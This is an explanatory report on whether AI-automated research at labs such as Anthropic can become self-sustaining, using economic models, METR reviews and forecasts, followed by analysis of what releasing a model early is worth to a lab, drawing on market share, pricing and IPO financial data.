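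Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the argument in advance, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. They still suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new types of work that agents can't do, because some results would be hard to dismiss. The expanding-pie picture would look right if this continued for years while progress sped up, and wrong if people's remaining work shrank to almost nothing. In the second case, the pace of progress would show whether research was exploding or fizzling.

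## Working out whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Agents could double the speed of a lab's research and then speed it up no further, or each improvement could help produce a bigger one. The outcome depends on how much a better model speeds up work on the next one, and on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Economists can combine these factors into a single number, but labs have never published some of the data needed to calculate it.

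### The loop, one link at a time

Cunningham and colleagues begin with a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which doesn't include AI. Researchers make algorithms more efficient, and the current level of efficiency affects how hard the next improvement is, because past discoveries can make new ones easier but also use up the obvious ideas. With a fixed number of researchers, progress speeds up only if a 1% higher level of efficiency raises the yearly improvement by more than 1%. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the increase is well below 1%, so they need more and more research to keep improving at a steady percentage rate. Researchers studying software and AI algorithms have reached the same conclusion.

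AI adds a second route. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, the models add to the lab's research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Progress can then speed up without any growth in outside inputs if

return to research × response of research effort × response of capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity. The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that a lab eventually gets from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The response of research effort measures how much more a lab can get done when its models become more capable. The response of capability measures how much more capable models become when algorithms improve but training compute stays the same. If A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ its yearly improvement, R research effort and C capability, and ε(Y, X) is the percentage change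 in Y from a 1% change in X, the condition is

[ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Suppose a lab permanently raises its research effort by 1% by hiring people, and the return to research is 1. Without help from AI, its algorithms would eventually be 1% more efficient than they would have been without the new staff. If the product of the three terms is 0.5, that gain adds another 0.5% to research effort, which raises efficiency by a further 0.5%. The next round adds 0.25%, and so on, for a total gain of 2%. The loop doubles the gain from the new staff, but progress still slows if the lab stops adding people and chips. If the product is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the lab no longer needs to add people or chips to keep progress from slowing.

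### Putting numbers into the condition

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works only if progress has been fairly steady. Algorithmic efficiency in pre-training has roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at leading labs have grown by a factor of two to three a year and the stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3, so Cunningham and colleagues assume research effort has also tripled each year. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

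The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that better algorithms and more training compute raise a model's score in the same way, so the known effect of compute can stand in for the unknown effect of algorithms. Counting one ECI point as one unit of log capability, the response is 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points and a tripling adds about seven.

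With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether this happens. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. If uplift went from none (1x) to 4x over those 16 points, each point increased it by about 9% (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). The product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, which is well below the threshold.

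This estimate combines the uplift from one model with the score of another, and it is probably too high because staff reported the 4x figure about themselves. It also treats uplift for people as a gain in total research effort. If people's work makes up only a third of that effort, a 4x uplift raises the total by about 1.6 times. The table shows how the product changes with this and two other assumptions. Only the 0.56 is an estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. The other values are recalculated with the same formula.

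| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Algorithms improve 3x a year | 3.5x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 4x | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 4x, for a third of research effort | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The 2x row is the top of the range METR found when it asked technical workers about value. The 3.5x and 10x columns use published estimates that cover the whole process of making a model, including post-training. Only a 4x uplift combined with 10x algorithmic progress crosses the threshold.

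That combination is hard to reconcile with the ECI data. If algorithms improved tenfold each year and the response of capability were 6.5, algorithms alone would add 15 points a year. Epoch AI measures about 14 points a year from all sources, including growth in training compute. The 3x figure fits better because it adds only about seven points a year. If training compute still grows by four to five times a year, as it did until 2024, that adds another nine or ten, for a total of about 16 or 17.

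A different calculation also suggests that the threshold is some way off. Labs can expand their AI workforce by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. Older estimates imply that gaining one ECI point has the same effect as running roughly 16–35% more copies. Agents are only one part of research effort, so the effect on the total depends on how much of its research budget a lab spends on running them. For one ECI point to add 15% to research effort, agents would have to take up about half the budget on the most favourable estimate, and even the whole budget wouldn't be enough on the least favourable. No lab has published that share, though the 100-fold growth in OpenAI's internal use of coding models suggests that it was tiny until recently.

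### Why an average can mislead

The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on how much the next ECI point adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to add more. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 was too weak to help them at all. The loop could therefore be above the threshold now even though the average since early 2025 is below it.

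In Anthropic's later Slack polls, reported uplift doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model, which would support that if the polls were reliable. Taken at face value, the polls would put the loop above the threshold if the internal model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But METR gave the polls little weight, and the polls too measure people's productivity, not the lab's total research effort.

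The main condition also leaves out gains in inference efficiency. If agents find ways to run models with less compute, a lab can run more agents on the same chips, and some of those agents can look for further efficiency gains. In an extended version of the model, the strength of this second loop adds to that of the first, so the total could exceed 1 even if neither loop does alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending.

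### Growth spurts and narrow progress

A speed-up that crosses the threshold can later fall back below it, because agents are better at improving some algorithms than others and the easy ones can run out. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each need 50 units of compute, and agents can improve only the first. Making that step ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it a hundred times more efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can also improve the other step.

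A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, agents can at most double the code's speed.

The loop could also produce models that keep improving at AI research without improving much at other work. The condition only requires a model to be good at finding better algorithms, not at law or medicine. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which feed back into research, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. Narrow progress would probably extend to software and much of mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. It could spread further if, for example, a system built to score well on benchmarks discovered how to learn new tasks from very few examples.

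The ECI combines benchmark results, and many benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. A rapid rise in the index could therefore reflect narrow acceleration, while research judgement, the skill agents most clearly lacked in the shadow evaluations, improved much more slowly.

### Whether algorithms can improve without more compute

By definition, self-sustaining acceleration has to work with a fixed amount of training compute. AI has no history of this kind of progress, because labs have kept adding compute as algorithms improved. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic progress in pre-training depends on scale. It was about 2.5x a year at the size of the largest models but only 1.5x a year in small ones. Some of the best-known improvements help much more when a lab has a lot of compute.

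Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing, because the lab doesn't have enough compute to benefit from the better algorithms. Automated researchers could keep making discoveries in this situation, but their models wouldn't get any better until more chips arrived.

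The real relationship is unlikely to be so strict. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because labs were building large models. A lab with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as academics with little compute already do. Nobody knows how much progress that search would bring. The calibration above doesn't account for the problem, since it assumes algorithms help equally at every scale.

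People who expect a "software intelligence explosion" think that feedback could overcome these limits once AI can do all of the research. A lab could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and find that software has probably improved faster. If so, the return to research is above 1. Software that is 1% more efficient would also give a fully automated lab the equivalent of at least 1% more researchers, so the other two terms would no longer limit the loop, and whether it could sustain itself would depend only on the return.

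By Cunningham and colleagues' own figures, that return is exactly 1, the boundary between fizzling out and accelerating. The difference comes mostly from what counts as research effort. If only staff count, and their number has grown by a factor of two to three a year while algorithms have improved threefold, the return is between 1 and 1.6. Counting experimental compute as well brings it back to about 1.

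The choice also affects what happens when the supply of chips stops growing. If past progress came mainly from people's ideas, millions of automated researchers could replace and outdo human researchers, but if it came mainly from ever larger experiments, they would be competing for the same chips. If experiments account for half of research effort and a lab can't run any more of them, the return to research would have to be above 2, instead of 1, for the speed-up to sustain itself.

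People who expect the explosion answer that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. This has been true of experiments of a given size. It helps less if experiments have to grow along with the models, and Whitfill and Wu couldn't tell from their data whether experiments have to grow this way.

### Delay, and how much reaches the next model

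A fully automated lab would still have to wait for each new model to finish training before that model could help with research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in a model of the same loop. Its threshold resembles the number that epidemiologists use to tell whether an infection will spread:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the potential gain in research productivity from a more capable AI system, σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder, and χ is the fraction of the potential gain that survives testing, review and training and ends up in the next model. Burtsev calls χ operational closure. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

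Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2. If every gain reaches the next model, R is 1.5. If half of the gains are lost because their code fails review or nobody has the chips to test them, R falls to 0.75. Faster testing could then bring R above the threshold without better models. Closure also differs from autonomy. It can be high in a lab where people efficiently check and combine agents' work, and low in one where agents work alone but produce what some OpenAI researchers call "AI slop".

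The delay between an improvement and its use in a new model limits how quickly a gain can grow, though it doesn't affect whether R is above 1. A gain can multiply by at most R in each cycle, however fast the research goes. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 in a year. If a cycle takes three months, the limit is a factor of about five.

Extra spending makes progress faster in this model without changing R, because gains and diminishing returns both arrive sooner. A lab can therefore improve its models very quickly while R is below 1. R can also be above 1 for some time before anyone could tell from the lab's benchmark scores. Burtsev concludes that the speed of progress alone isn't evidence either way, and that researchers need to measure the gain and the rising difficulty over several generations of models.

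Burtsev also shows how acceleration can end. In his reference case, progress x runs from 0 (the present) to 1 (the limit of what the current approach to AI can achieve), and σ is 2 / (1 − x). If the gain that reaches the next model stays at 3, R starts at 1.5 and falls below 1 a third of the way to the limit. A major discovery could move the limit. These values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real lab.

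Several labs can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. Two labs might each have an R of 0.8 from their own work and each gain another 0.3 from the other's discoveries, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Their combined R would then be 1.1. An estimate for a single company, such as the 0.56 above, could therefore understate the feedback across the industry. Secrecy, such as Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's report, weakens the feedback between labs.

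### Comparing the models with recent progress

The leading AI models have gained a fairly steady 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or 16.4 on OpenAI's version, while labs were rapidly adding staff and chips. Models of the feedback loop predict steady growth from rapidly growing inputs when the loop is below the threshold for sustaining itself, but a loop just above the threshold might look the same at first.

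Anthropic's progress is harder to explain this way, because METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. But a doubling doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. If outside inputs kept growing at the same rate, a product of 0.56 would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would with no feedback. The company's capability index would speed up by less than that, since training compute wouldn't be growing any faster. Still, feedback well below the threshold could produce a large part of the acceleration.

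METR looked for signs that the acceleration would soon end and, according to Infobae, saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the review. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't use it to improve the estimates above.

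Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which commentators describe as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In February, the company argued that the risk from automated research was low, but METR (2026) reviewed its case in May 2026 and found that it didn't adequately support that conclusion. The case relied on a small staff survey and didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. According to KSL, METR said in a later review that Anthropic's public risk report in August also understated the acceleration under way.

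Based on METR's November report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether it has may depend on which causes of the speed-up count, since METR's estimates imply a speed-up of about 2x from all causes but only about 1.7x from AI alone. McCandlish has promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces in full. In either case, the threshold is about speed, so a company could cross it with a loop that still depended on more chips and staff every year.

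The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that AI has had such a large effect. He argues that Anthropic's public models improved quickly in part because the company was catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that much of the acceleration came from labs increasing their spending and other inputs faster. The analysis doesn't settle how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but labs can also spend on experiments, data and people.

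Naam's main evidence is agents' performance on real work at OpenAI and Google. On his reading, they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting ECI scores into METR's time horizon gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long. If he is right, a rise in the index adds much less to research effort than it seems to, and the weakest link in the loop is the one for which Cunningham and colleagues had the least data.

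Measuring at an 80% success rate makes the gap look especially large. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so the task length at a 50% success rate would probably be an hour or two. Naam acknowledges that part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks with generally skilled people, while an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If growth is exponential, even a hundredfold gap would close in seven doublings, or a little over two years at the four-month doubling time Anthropic cites.

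Naam's stronger point is that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the best-known forecasts implied. That is only a few months of data, and researchers may have been giving the agents harder work as the agents improved. Another year of the same pattern would be strong evidence that benchmark scores no longer tracked how much useful research the agents could do.

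### Forecasts

In May 2026, Clark forecast about a 60% chance that a model will train its own successor by the end of 2028. He put the chance for 2027 at only 30%, because he thinks AI research needs some creativity that models haven't yet shown. OpenAI is still aiming to have its automated researcher by March 2028. In November, it said that its progress reports "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

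METR's November report persuaded some people to expect full recursive self-improvement sooner. thezvi writes that, on a simple extrapolation, it may be less than a year away. He also puts the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Naam looks at a different part of the scenario and reaches nearly the opposite view. Its forecast implied that agents would by now be doing tasks that take several months, and he calculates that this overstates what they do at OpenAI and Google by more than a hundred times. The scenario may therefore have been too cautious about how much AI would speed up research and far too optimistic about how long agents could work alone. Its writers have since revised their forecasts.

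Forecasters outside the labs have been more sceptical. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 8%. Both groups answered before the acceleration at Anthropic, which surprised even well-informed observers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

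METR's range for Anthropic already extends to a threefold speed-up, though this is a speed-up in one company's benchmark scores, not in effective compute. The lower end, a 1.3-fold speed-up, would fit Greenblatt's forecast.

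## Working out what an early release is worth to a lab

A lab that has finished training a model can release it now or work on it for another month. Waiting might make the model better or safer, but it delays the income that pays for chips and research, and a rival could release something similar in the meantime. How much money the lab loses by waiting depends mostly on why the model loses value. If the cause is rivals' progress, the model loses value whether or not it is on sale, but if the decline starts only at release, the lab loses little by waiting.

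### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a new model earns a margin of $200 million in its first month, where margin means revenue minus the cost of running the model for customers. The margin then falls by 15% a month. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works. Over six months, the model earns

200 × (1 − 0.85⁶) / 0.15 ≈ $830 million

and over its whole life it earns 200 / 0.15, or about $1.33 billion.

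Now suppose the lab releases the model a month late. If the margin falls because rivals keep improving, the model earns only $170 million in its first month on sale, and its lifetime margin drops to $1.13 billion. The delay costs the lab $200 million, or 15% of the lifetime margin it would have earned on time. A three-month delay would cost 39%.

The margin might instead start to fall only at release, because rivals need access to a model to copy it, for example by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate its outputs). If the lab delays release by a month, it then earns the same $1.33 billion, but one month later. At an interest rate of 1% a month, that costs it about $13 million.

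The two causes can also act together. The table splits the 15% decline between them and leaves out interest. The last column shows how much more the model would have to earn to make up for a month's delay.

| Monthly decline caused by rivals' progress | Cost of a month's delay | Extra earnings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $200 million | 18% |
| 10% | $133 million | 11% |
| 5% | $67 million | 5% |
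| 0% | None | None |

A real lab also has older models on sale. If the previous model would earn $120 million from the same customers during the month of delay, the lab loses $80 million instead of $200 million. But if a successor is due to replace the new model on a fixed date six months away, a month's delay removes one month of sales. Even if the monthly margin starts to decline only at release, the lab loses the sixth month's margin of $89 million.

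### How long a model stays ahead

The best model used to keep its lead for much longer than it does now. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studies the market for models sold through APIs, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led a combined benchmark index for roughly a year. From about April 2024, the lead changed hands more often and by smaller margins.

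Usage changed quickly too. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from many companies, the ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens that month. They had handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year.

Labs have also shortened the time between releases. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, with three more Opus models by February 2026, or one every three months. It then released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 by late September, less than two months apart on average. OpenAI took four months to replace GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 in 2025, but only about two to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. More frequent releases don't prove that models lose their value faster, though, because some of these releases were small improvements.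 Opus 4.8, for example, scores only one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a rival shortening a model's life. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) write in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months, and they attribute GPT-5's short time as OpenAI's leading model to outside competition. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that wears out quickly, because a lab has to earn its money from a model before a rival or successor makes it obsolete.

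PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, gives benchmark leads a half-life of 6 to 12 months. If margins faded at the same rate, they would fall by 6–11% a month. The 15% in the example corresponds to a half-life of just over four months. PitchBook's analysts also argue that the cost of switching to another supplier lasts longer than a benchmark lead, so a lab could fall behind on benchmarks and still keep most of its customers.

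### Whether customers leave

Demirer and colleagues' data give some support to that argument. When Anthropic released a new model in its mid-priced Sonnet line, the model mostly took usage from older Sonnets and had little effect on demand for other companies' models. A lab that delays this kind of release keeps many of the same customers on the old model, so it loses less than the new model's sales figures suggest.

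Shares of usage can also exaggerate how many customers leave. In late August 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share of usage while Google's and Anthropic's shares fell, but Demirer and colleagues found that the new model didn't immediately reduce the use of other models. Both can be true if the model mostly brought in new usage, because a lab can sell as much as before and still lose share when the market grows.

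Many firms don't actively shop around. In any given month, more than half of the firms in the study used only one model. The share using several doubled from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. They seem to use the other models more for experiments than as regular alternatives.

Programmers are the main exception. On OpenRouter they moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 almost as soon as each came out, while people using models for trivia and marketing were slower to switch. Most customers also don't buy the best model. In December 2025, the top model scored above 0.7 on the benchmark index, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. An early release is therefore worth most to a lab that sells mainly to programmers, as Anthropic does.

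OpenRouter's users are mostly start-ups and app developers, who can easily change models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, also covers larger businesses. Customers who pay by usage provide the "substantial majority" of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

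According to Sacra, a research firm, Anthropic's five largest customers generated 21% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They therefore spent about $235 million a month each on average. If Anthropic still kept 85% of revenue after serving costs, as it did in the first half of the year, losing one of them would have cost it about $200 million a month on average, as much as the whole model is worth in the example.

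So far, customers have mostly spent more. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, so a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even counting those who left.

Anthropic's third quarter offers partial evidence of how sales change when a lab's models fall behind. Its revenue had grown by about 150% between the first and second quarters, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but grew by only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with their rivals. He writes that people disliked several Opus releases, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter because of Opus 5.5, which he considered clearly the best model available when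 he wrote. If it does, that would strengthen the case that sales depend on which lab's models are ahead. The evidence so far is weak, because some observers attribute the slowdown to the season, and a shortage of chips may also have limited sales.

Even in a bad quarter, though, Anthropic's revenue grew by more than $5 billion. Suppose a model's share of sales falls by 15% a month while total sales grow by 13% a month, Anthropic's average rate in the third quarter. The model's margin then falls by less than 4% a month, and its total margin over its lifetime rises from $1.33 billion to about $5 billion. A month's delay still costs up to $200 million, but that is only 4% of the total.

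The evidence fits a mix of the two causes better than either one alone. Rivals' progress clearly shortens how long a model leads the field, but many customers stay with their supplier or move to its next model. Monthly margins for individual models would show how large each effect is, but nobody has published them.

### Two different price trends

Claims that AI is rapidly getting cheaper usually refer to the price of a fixed level of ability. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at each level and found that the price of a GPT-4-class model fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of equivalent performance typically falls 50-fold a year. These are declines of about 25% and 28% a month. If a lab had to match the price of the cheapest equivalent model, its revenue per token would therefore fall much faster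 than in the example.

Labs with closed models, which only they and their partners can run, mostly don't match it. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Weighted by usage, their prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. New versions also tended to cost about the same as the ones they replaced.

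As a result, the average price developers paid barely changed in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, but they got better models for their money. A closed lab therefore loses revenue on an ageing model more because customers switch to other models than because it cuts the price.

The price of a token is also different from the price of a finished task. A model that costs half as much per token but needs three times as many tokens makes the task 50% more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic's figures, according to which Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 made typical workloads about 25% cheaper than Fable 5 did. Anthropic attributes this to lower prices and greater efficiency, and says it preserved its margins. Each figure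 covers a single upgrade, so they don't give a yearly rate, but they show that a lab can charge customers less without reducing its margins.

Open-weight models put the most direct pressure on prices, because any company with enough chips can run them. Demirer and colleagues found that they were about 87% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark score. In a newer example with a similar gap, a comment on the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* gives a standard price of $3.48 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 86% less than the $25 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Dubach gives a more extreme case, in which a small Qwen model matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Sonnet.

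Most customers have stayed with closed models despite such large discounts. On OpenRouter, open models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (These figures contradict the paper's introduction, where the share stays below 30%.) Benchmarks may miss differences that matter in practice, or customers may be paying for privacy, support and a familiar name. Dubach also cites Stanford HAI's finding that the performance gap between open and closed models shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year. If customers start to believe the two are equivalent, closed labs will find it much harder to charge a premium for anything but their newest models.

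A closed lab could respond by cutting its prices, but preliminary estimates by Demirer and colleagues suggest that it would gain little in the short run. They put the price elasticity of demand just above one, so a 1% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 1%. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 10% cut would raise usage by 12% but revenue by only 1%, and the lab would have to pay to serve the extra usage. Its profit after serving costs would fall by about 1% if those costs were 15% of revenue before the cut, and by more than a fifth if they were two-thirds.

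The estimate comes from day-to-day price differences between companies selling the same model. A business choosing a supplier for the next two years might care much more about price.

### Whether a model earns back its cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that individual models can make money even when the company building them doesn't. In his example, as Dubach summarises it, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million. The company still reports a loss because by then it is paying for a successor that costs about ten times as much, or $1 billion. If it spent all of that while earning the $200 million, it would lose $800 million.

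Sevilla and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish the finances of individual models, so they used press reports to estimate revenue and costs for all its products between August 7 and December 11, 2025, when GPT-5 and its update GPT-5.1 were the company's leading models. Revenue was about $6 billion, and running the models cost about $4 billion, including the cost of serving free users. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, or 30% of revenue based on the unrounded figures.

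Staff pay, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which probably pushed it into a loss. In the four months before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development. At the same rate of gross profit, it would have needed about ten months to recover that money, but GPT-5 was its leading model for only four.

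The comparison is rough because some of the research will also help later models, and some of the revenue would have come in without GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues call the comparison illustrative and add that a model can lose money and still be a good investment, since it attracts customers and makes it easier to raise funds for the next one.

A model that never recovers its development cost can still be worth releasing early, because the lab has already spent that money by the time the model is ready, and the release date affects only the future margin. But a delay can greatly lengthen the time it takes to break even. Suppose the model in the first example cost $1 billion to develop. It would recover that in about eight and a half months if released on time. If rivals' progress were the only reason its value fell, a model released a month late would take 13 months from its release to break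 even.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic's recent finances look much better than OpenAI's did in 2025. The table uses figures that Tom's Hardware took or estimated from the share-offering document.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Share of revenue kept once customers are served | 12% | 85% |
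| Share kept after also paying partners and for marketing | 2% | 66% |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion |

The 85% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, which includes the cost of free users. Including the cost of free access to Claude, at most $640 million, would reduce Anthropic's figure only to about 81%.

These accounts support Amodei's argument better than GPT-5 does. Over six months, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion left after paying for serving, partners and marketing. In all of 2025, it had spent $7.33 billion on compute for research and customers combined, out of $12.65 billion in total operating expenses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. But its revenue had grown 14-fold in a year. If growth were slower, revenue from each generation of models would be less likely to cover the cost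 of the next.

Anthropic was also only just profitable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports a first operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter, but a loss of $693 million for the half-year. The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge that grew with the company's valuation. OpenAI has filed its documents confidentially and postponed its listing until next year, so outsiders can't yet make the same comparison for 2026.

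Anthropic's compute costs affect what an early release is worth because the company buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and its bill doesn't change with demand from month to month. If it loses a sale because a model is late, it still has to pay for the chips, so it loses nearly the full revenue unless it can use the chips for research instead. If one of its top five customers stopped paying for a month, Anthropic would lose about $235 million, rather than only the $200 million margin.

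However, Anthropic also told investors that its customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. When every chip is busy, a new model can increase sales only by bringing in more money per chip, through a higher price or more efficient use of the hardware. This makes an early release less valuable if the new model is better but more expensive to run.

That shortage may not last. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year. It can't cancel most of these deals, so it needs sales to keep growing quickly. Falling behind would then cost it more than it does now.

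### What investors pay for

A release can bring a lab investment as well as sales. Labs depend on investors, who judge them partly by whether their latest models are ahead of competitors'.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18 and sold about 956 million of them, raising roughly $79 billion (Anthropic, 2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total at more than $107 billion, including private sales and the founders' own shares. If a well-timed release had raised the price by 1%, Anthropic would have received about $790 million more, nearly four times the first month's margin in the example.

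It's impossible to say whether any release did this. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 about two months before the sale, but many other things affected the price, and the shares ended their first day of trading 17% above it. The evidence that investors react to slower growth is better. Thezvi infers from prediction markets that the company's expected value fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. At the offering's $1.5 trillion valuation, that would be $60 billion, and he thinks the fall would have been larger if people hadn't already known that Anthropic's models were struggling.

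A lab that is about to raise money may have a much stronger reason to release a model than its expected sales alone would give it. Investors can also give it a reason to wait, since a model that disappointed customers or caused a serious accident could reduce the lab's valuation by far more than the margin it would lose by waiting a month.

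## Finding out whether release schedules and prices change what labs research

A lab that can lose hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing a model late has a reason to favour research that will be ready in time. The hypothesis is that release pressure moves staff and compute towards work that pays off within one release cycle, which in 2026 has often meant about two months, and has results that are easy to measure. Such work includes cheaper inference, smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, post-training and coding ability. Slow and uncertain work, such as new architectures and new learning methods, would lose out. (An architecture is a model's basic design. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.)

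A proper test would compare a lab with an identical one that had no competitors, but no such pair exists. Most of the evidence about AI labs is testimony from people with something to gain. Economists have found better comparisons in medicine and biology, where companies and scientists face similar pressure.

### Why slow projects lose out

Suppose two research projects cost the same, and each will be worth $100 million when it is finished. One takes two months and the other two years. The lab discounts future money by 1% a month, and each month there is a 3% chance that a rival finishes first and leaves the project worthless. Today the short project is worth about $92 million and the long one about $38 million, so the long project would have to be worth 2.4 times as much when finished to match the short one. Without rivals, it would have to be worth only about 1.2 times as much.

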